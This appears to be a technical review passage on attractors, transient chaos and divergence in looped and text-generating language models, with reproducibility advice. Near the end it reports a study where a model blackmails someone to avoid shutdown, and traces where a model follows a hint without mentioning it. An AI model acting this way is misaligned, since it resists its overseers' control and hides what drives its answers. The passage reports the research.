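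Early in training, the model had many attractors, most of them wrong answers. Each run converged smoothly to a nearby one, and the map of settling times had no fractal structure. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points became unstable and the model began to solve the problems. At the same point, the basin entropy jumped, and the Jacobian along the runs developed eigenvalues above 1 in magnitude. Runs now passed close to these wrong answers before continuing to the right one.

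Training seems to have raised μ, the growth factor at the wrong answers, from just below 1 to just above it. A model can become accurate this way without removing the wrong answers from its state space, but this causes delays.

Lai and colleagues then separated the unknowns into two kinds. Some follow by direct substitution. If x₁ = 2 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, then x₂ must be 2, because 2 + 2 = 4, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. Others, which they call core variables, require combining several equations. Given x₃ + x₄ = 0 and x₃ + 2x₄ = 1, subtracting the first equation from the second gives x₄ = 1, and then x₃ = 2. Before the change in training, all the finite-time Lyapunov exponents were negative. Afterwards some were positive, but only for the core variables.

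This is the most direct evidence that local expansion accompanies multi-step reasoning in a looped model, but it comes from one small model on one task and doesn't show that the model needed the expansion to solve the core variables.

### A solver built to be chaotic for a while

The link between hard problems and temporary chaos is older than these models. Boolean satisfiability asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "x is true or y is false". We can write a Sudoku puzzle in this form by giving each possible digit in each cell its own variable. *Optimization hardness as transient chaos in an analog approach to constraint satisfaction* (2012), by Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai, describes a system of differential equations they designed, whose state moves continuously until it reaches a satisfying choice.

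On hard problems, the state moves chaotically before it settles. The probability p(t) that a run has not settled by time t falls roughly as e^(−κt), where κ is the escape rate. A single saddle point also produces exponential decay. If starting points are spread evenly between 0 and 1 along its unstable direction, and each loop multiplies their distance from the saddle by μ, the share still nearby after N loops is μ⁻ᴺ, so κ = ln μ per loop.

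*The Chaos Within Sudoku* (2012) rates puzzles by their escape rate κ on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold smaller κ adds 1 to the score. A puzzle that the Guardian called its hardest in 2010 scores 2.82, and another well-known hard puzzle scores 2.93. A score of 2.93 means κ is about 0.0012, so half of the runs are still searching after about 590 units of the solver's time.

Sumi, Varga and colleagues (2016), in *Order-to-chaos transition in the hardness of random Boolean satisfiability problems*, found that the same solver's motion changes from orderly to chaotic on random problems. The change doesn't occur when each clause has only two variables, a version of the problem that ordinary algorithms solve quickly. In this solver, at least, chaos appears on the kind of problem that is also hard for other methods.

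Measures of hardness don't always agree, though. *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* (2025) compares several, and all five levels of one puzzle website are rated medium by escape rate but hard by a measure based on the number of trial steps a human solver would need.

### Are the delays inevitable?

Lai and colleagues conclude that reasoning slowdowns are "an inevitable consequence of problem hardness in modern artificial intelligence models". They measured looped models on puzzles and arithmetic. None of these models wrote out its reasoning as text, although the paper opens by discussing overthinking in models that do.

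Much of the evidence also defines hardness by the model's own performance. The main comparison plots basin entropy against the number of loops the model needed, so a puzzle counts as hard if that model is slow on it. The link is weaker in at least one case that uses an outside measure. Krishna and colleagues found that the puzzles their TRM never solved were rated no harder than the others, with a slightly lower median rating. HRM's failures on grids with one blank cell show that a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the puzzle's difficulty.

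The linear equations are another difficulty for the claim. Gaussian elimination solves eight equations modulo 3 in at most a few hundred operations, with no trial and error. If a trained model shows transient chaos on such a problem, the chaos comes from the method the model learned, not from the problem.

Restarts also show that many delays depend on where the run happened to start, and that a better start avoids them. When Illouz allowed up to 64 further passes, restarting from a random answer state recovered 96% of the Sudoku failures, while continuing unchanged recovered 82%. On the other puzzles, the figures were 54% and 20%. If every run had the same constant chance of escape at each loop, restarting would do no better than continuing.

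Design matters as well, since part of the Fixed-Point Reasoner's delay on Sudoku comes from its own slow oscillations, not from the puzzles.

Despite these objections, a weaker claim still holds, which is that looped models trained in the usual way on constraint puzzles tend to pass near wrong answers before they settle, and take longer to settle when they do. To test the stronger claim, we could retrain the small model on the linear equations with a penalty on positive finite-time exponents. If it still learned to solve the core variables, and its settling times varied smoothly with the starting state, then transient chaos would be one way to solve them but not a necessary one. If it could solve only the variables that need direct substitution, that would be the first causal evidence that this kind of model needs expansion to leave wrong answers.

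## Convergence and divergence in generated text

A looped model passes its whole state to the next loop, so a tiny difference between two runs can grow from loop to loop. A model that generates text passes on only the token it picked, so two runs that pick the same token get the same next input, however much their hidden vectors differ.

Some of the difference can survive, because the model stores keys and values for earlier tokens and later tokens attend to them. But if we recomputed the keys and values from the text in exact arithmetic, two runs with the same text would have the same state. Picking a token therefore removes small errors, much as the tanh network for parity does at each update.

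### Close calls and random draws

Suppose a model always picks the most likely token, and we run it twice on the same prompt. In the second run, a small perturbation reduces the top token's lead over the runner-up by 0.002 at every step. If the lead in the first run is 1.5, both runs produce the same token, but if it is 0.001, they produce different tokens, and the model's input differs between the runs from then on.

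The time until two runs first produce different tokens shows whether the hidden difference between them is growing. If the difference stays constant and one token in 1,000 has an advantage over the runner-up below 0.002, the runs first differ after about 1,000 tokens. With a nudge a tenth as large, they would first differ after about 10,000 tokens, provided small advantages are evenly spread. If the hidden difference instead grows at a Lyapunov exponent of 0.69 per token, the smaller nudge delays the split by only about three tokens.

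Random sampling makes runs differ even without any instability. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two independent draws from the same state disagree 18% of the time. After 20 such tokens, only about 2% of pairs still match. A test of how a small change affects a run therefore has to use the same random numbers with and without the change. If the model writes the first token whenever the random number is below its probability, a change that raises that probability from 0.900 to 0.901 alters the token in only one of 1,000 draws on average.

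### Jumps in a small reasoning model

Jaca and colleagues used fixed decoding to avoid random draws. They added random vectors of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to a prompt's embeddings and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answer it. In about 90% of pairs, the distance between hidden states jumped at the first differing token.

They interpret this as chaos, in which attention amplifies the nudge until it changes a token. But the distance they measured didn't grow before the first differing token, so a constant or shrinking difference could have had the same effect once the top two candidate tokens were nearly tied. Plotting the number of matching tokens against the size of the nudge would help distinguish these explanations.

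The nudge also stays in the prompt, which later tokens keep attending to, so it resembles the noise that Duraipandian and colleagues added to COCONUT's questions. Limiting attention to the last w tokens supports this comparison. With w = 1, nothing could carry the nudge forward, and the runs never diverged. They diverged almost at once with other very small windows and after a delay with large ones. With intermediate windows they never diverged, because the nudged prompt left the window while the texts still matched.

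In that case the difference between the runs disappears completely. Each of the model's 28 layers reaches back at most w − 1 tokens, so a prediction can't depend on anything more than 28(w − 1) tokens earlier. The nudge in this test was 0.0001, below the range chosen elsewhere to stay above rounding errors, so rounding may have caused some of the divergences.

Strictly, deterministic decoding with a fixed-length window of text can't be chaotic forever, because there are finitely many possible windows and the text must eventually repeat. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a window of 3,096 tokens, the number of possible windows has about 16,000 digits, so this limit has no practical effect.

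Jaca and colleagues also measured which parts of a layer expand a nudge during a single pass:

- **The MLP** stretches the most expansive direction in every layer, and the average squared stretch over all directions exceeds 1 in all but the first few layers.
- **Attention** also stretches some directions in every layer, by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Averaging over tokens can't do this beyond what the fixed weight matrices allow. The rest comes from the nudge changing how much attention each token receives.
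- **Normalisation** usually contracts. If it rescales a vector of length 5 to length 1, a sideways nudge of 0.1 shrinks to 0.02, and a small nudge along the vector disappears.

The residual stream carries the original nudge past each of these operations. Over the whole pass, the nudge grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last few. A second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, gave the same layer results, but the evidence on diverging text comes from only one model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

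### Feeding back an average instead of a word

The model avoids rounding to a single token if it reads an average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Jones, in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, calls this average a soft token and studies the map from one soft token to the next.

| | Ordinary generation | Soft-token map |
|---|---|---|
| Next input | the embedding of one token | a weighted average of all embeddings |
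| Context | grows by one token per step | a fixed prompt and the latest soft token |
| Randomness | usually a random draw | none |
| A small change in the probabilities | usually leaves the next input unchanged | always changes the average slightly |

Because the prompt and window are fixed, the same map applies at every step, so Lyapunov exponents can be used directly. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings 1 and −1, and the model scores them 2x and −2x after reading x. At temperature T, the next soft token is tanh(2x/T). At T = 1, this is the map with two attractors from earlier sections. At T = 4, it is tanh(0.5x), and every run converges to 0. As T approaches 0, the soft token approaches 1 or −1, which is fixed decoding.

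For a real model whose input and output embeddings are the same, the Jacobian is

DF = (1/T) Σ J,

where J is the Jacobian of the transformer's final hidden state with respect to its input, and Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities. In the two-token example, Σ is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first token. It is 1 when the tokens are equally likely and 0.04 when p = 0.99. At high temperatures, 1/T makes the map contract. At low temperatures, one token usually dominates and Σ nearly vanishes. Jones found chaos between these extremes, where several tokens compete.

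The most detailed results come from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a fixed vector added to the residual stream. On one grid of 262,144 settings, 30% were chaotic, meaning that the largest exponent was above 0.001 and no cycle of up to 32 steps appeared. In a sample of 192 of these, 143 remained chaotic for 100,000 steps, and the others were long transients that ended in cycles. The cycles repeat short texts. In one, the most probable tokens cycle through a blank line, "The" and "existence". At the same setting, another starting state leads to a cycle that repeats "is it". Varying the temperature without the added vector produced chaos in 11 of 14 models on regular grids.

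Jones then ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. Graphics processors add numbers in a different order for different batch shapes, so the sums round differently.

| After a change of batch layout | Chaotic loops | Periodic loops |
|---|---|---|
| States moved more than 1% apart | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Most probable tokens differed in the last 500 steps | 173 of 192 | 7 of 192 |

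The repeated runs were identical to the last bit when the batch shapes were held fixed. The chaotic runs diverged at about the time predicted from their exponents. For example, at an exponent of 0.3, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 1% in about 107 steps.

These runs used 64-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, a rounding error can be about 0.4%, and nearly all runs, including periodic ones, separated within one or two steps. At that precision, we can't infer that two runs will stay close from the fact that a loop is periodic.

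Chaos in this map also predicted little about accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on two-digit multiplications whose prompts produced chaotic loops, but the gap disappeared once Jones accounted for problem difficulty.

### Paraphrases that alternate

When a model repeatedly rewrites a text, each complete rewrite counts as one step. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. In each round, the model produced ten candidates for each sentence, and the most probable one became the next input.

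After a few rounds of paraphrasing, the texts tended to alternate between two forms. In one example, a rule "serves as a safeguard" in one round and "acts as a protection" in the next. To measure this, Wang and colleagues calculated the edit distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier, scaled from 0 to 1, and subtracted the average from 1. An exact two-step cycle scores 1. Scores on English sentences included 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the cycles are approximate.

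Asking a model to paraphrase its own output repeatedly rules out a fixed point, because each paraphrase has to differ from its source. The model can easily comply by returning to the wording it was given one step earlier, which produces a cycle of two forms. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model that earlier version and asked for something different from both the current and earlier versions, it cycled through three forms.

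Changing 5% of the text after every round tests whether the cycle recovers from a disturbance. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Switching between models or prompts didn't remove the cycle either. This is some evidence of attraction, but the score compares a run with its own earlier text, so it doesn't show that two slightly different texts converge.

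Choosing the most probable candidate also favours repetition, and choosing one at random weakened the cycles. But models with stronger cycles generally preserved the meaning better, so each sentence seems to keep its own pair of forms. Differences in wording may therefore shrink while the content remains free to vary, like a neutral direction.

### Conversations between models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Some debates were between a model and a copy of itself, and others were between two different models. They converted every reply into a vector of 384 numbers, subtracted the average for the topic and compared the final replies.

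When models talked to their own copies, the conversations started in a shared region of this space and ended in different regions for different models. Some debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds, as did debates without assigned sides. The evidence for convergence is that a single model's conversations end in similar places from different starts. The separation between models isn't expansion, because each model is a different map.

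Ko and Geiping's separation score doesn't add much to this evidence. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's replies. They interpret values above 1 as separation, and all eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the average squared distance equals the spreads of both models plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score is above 1 whenever the other model's replies vary. Two models with identical sets of replies would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that.

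When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had talked to itself. The change ranged from 68.0% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to 1.3% farther apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping also estimated how far each model moved along the line from its own endpoint to its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%.

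Chance inflates these percentages because the movement and the line are both measured from the same self-play reply. If that reply was unusual, most other replies will lie closer to the partner. The models also moved sideways by about 80% of the line's length, so mixing two models doesn't simply average their behaviour.

### Answers that stop improving

A model can also repeatedly rewrite its answer to a problem to improve it. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, tested three methods of doing this on olympiad mathematics and games, with three models each. In one method, the model summarises its last answer and solves the problem again. In another, it criticises and revises its last answer. In the third, it writes 12 new answers at a time, each based on a random selection from the previous 12.

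In this study, an attractor is a smallest set of states that a run is unlikely to leave in the next round and that nearby states tend to enter. This definition allows for random sampling, but it is weaker than requiring that a run never leave. If a run has a 2% chance of leaving in each round, it stays for 50 rounds on average. The result also depends on how similar answers are grouped into states, here by comparing text embeddings.

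Across the 27 combinations of method, model and test, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within four states. The average was about 44% for summarising, 45% for criticising and 73% for the method with 12 answers. The 12-answer method ran for only five rounds in this comparison, so it provides less evidence that runs stay in an attractor for long.

An attractor is useful if it contains the right answer. Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same problem that both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, exactly one attractor contained only wrong answers, so at least 7.7% of the attractors were wrong on problems that the same method and model could solve. Since 74.7% of all runs ended in attractors, escaping these wrong ones could raise accuracy by about 5.8 points.

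To address this, they picked one of three models at random for each call. Switching models changes the map, as writing a digit into a blank cell does in a looped Sudoku solver, so a wrong answer that is an attractor for one model may not be one for another. The share of runs that entered an attractor early was 53% with GPT OSS 120B alone and 32% with the mixed models. Over a whole run, the mixed models also found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than independent attempts did.

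But mixing also moved runs away from correct answers, and GPT OSS 120B alone gave the best final accuracy. In the method with 12 answers, gradually returning to that model during the run raised final accuracy by 2.2 points on the olympiad problems and 2.3 on the games. So a model that revises its work needs to leave wrong answers more easily than right ones, and instability alone doesn't ensure this.

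### Do different texts reach the same answer?

Two solutions can differ in nearly every word and still reach the same answer. To measure convergence in answers, we can take two partial texts, let the model continue each many times, and compare the shares of final answers. The distance between the texts is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. It is 0 if both texts lead to the same answers equally often and 1 if they never lead to the same answer. If one text leads to "12" 90% of the time and the other 80%, and both lead to "15" otherwise, the distance is 0.1. With 100 continuations of each text, differences of up to about 14 percentage points can arise by chance when the shares are near 50%.

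Some steps matter little by this standard. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that when a model rewrites a sentence of its reasoning, the new one often resembles the original, because the preceding text largely determines it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) corrupted individual steps, let the model continue, and scored each step by how often corrupting it made a successful run fail. The average score was 0.41, so many runs recovered. Removing the less important steps raised the average for the rest to 0.88. The test covered only ten questions.

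Errors persist more when later steps rely on them. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave models a first step that contained all the reasoning for the right answer, but with the answer changed by 1 or 10. Accuracy was substantially lower than with the unaltered step. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), models worked through scientific problems over several turns, with and without a disturbance. The disturbance's effect could stay hidden for several turns until the reasoning used the affected information. Of the effects that lasted beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9% remained at the end.

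This resembles the delayed jumps in Jaca and colleagues' runs but has a different cause. Suppose a model computes 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 and miswrites 340 as 350. The mistake has no effect until the addition, which gives 418 instead of 408, preserving the error of 10 without amplifying it. The model can remove the error only by recalculating the product, which it can do because the question is still in its context.

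Recovery also depends on the kind of change. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered one step in a model's own correct reasoning and let the same model continue. Both changes in style and wrong content could impair recovery. Other experiments use errors written by another model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote a step with one subtle error for each of 100 problems. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) had Llama 3.1 405B corrupt the first 100 tokens of a solution, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, and measured accuracy as a share of the accuracy without the change.

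Inserting text that a model didn't write may give a misleading estimate of how well it recovers from its own mistakes. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared outside text with the model's own in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The inserted sentences expressed doubt or ethical concerns, and came either from outside or from the model's own alternative continuations at that point. Outside sentences changed the immediate plan in 62 to 65% of cases, and the model's own did so in 67%. Yet outside sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while the model's own reduced blackmail by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence. Most of the plan changes caused by outside sentences must therefore have faded.

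A fair test of recovery should use mistakes the model could plausibly have made itself. The blackmail results are about decisions, though, and may not apply to calculations.

Small influences can also add up without any single decisive step. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and kept the reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. As they copied more sentences from each trace into a prompt without the hint, the share of continuations that ended in the wrong answer usually rose gradually. This is closer to a repeated push in one direction than to the growth of a single error.

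### Larger movement in correct reasoning

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found that hidden states often move farther between tokens when a reasoning model solves a problem correctly. They measured the distance between the hidden states of consecutive tokens at every layer and averaged these distances over the run, giving more weight to the layers that changed a token's hidden state most.

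The difference between correct and incorrect runs was largest for reasoning models on mathematics problems. It was smaller on graduate-level science questions, on subjects that depend more on recall, and in models not trained specifically for reasoning. Correct solutions are often shorter, but on one set of mathematics problems the measure still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length.

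The measure follows only one run, like the ratio of step lengths used for CODI and COCONUT, so this result does not establish that correct reasoning expands differences between runs. Under −tanh(2z), for example, a state near 0.96 makes a large jump at every step while small gaps between runs shrink. Consecutive vectors in generated text also belong to different tokens, so they would differ even if two copies of the run stayed identical. Because Furuya and Tanimura use absolute distances, longer vectors can also raise the score.

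### What this means for reproducibility

Even under fixed decoding, a different batch layout can change which token a model picks when the top candidates are nearly tied. The effect on answers depends on the procedure. Jones ran Qwen2.5-7B on 256 GSM8K problems with two batch sizes and found that 2.3% of the answers changed with an ordinary written chain of thought and fixed decoding, compared with 21% with soft tokens.

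Rounding to words explains little of that gap. When the soft-token procedure fed back only the most probable token, 17.6% of the answers still changed. The procedure also solved only 22 to 30% of the problems, compared with 89% for ordinary chain of thought, so its answers may have been fragile for other reasons.

Three reasoning models that solved 74 to 90% of the problems provide a better comparison. Changing the batch layout changed 10 to 22% of their answers with ordinary sampled thinking and 15 to 29% with soft tokens. Almost all of these changes occurred on problems where the model reached its thinking or answer limit in at least one run. Among problems the model finished in both runs, 3 of 480 soft-token answers changed and none of the 477 sampled answers did. These problems were probably easier, but the result suggests that a changed answer often comes from an interrupted solution.

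A benchmark should report how many answers reached the token limit and how much the results varied over several runs. To study a particular failure, researchers should save the generated tokens as well as the prompt and random seed. They can then resample from any point in the saved text, even on a machine that would generate different text from the same prompt and seed.
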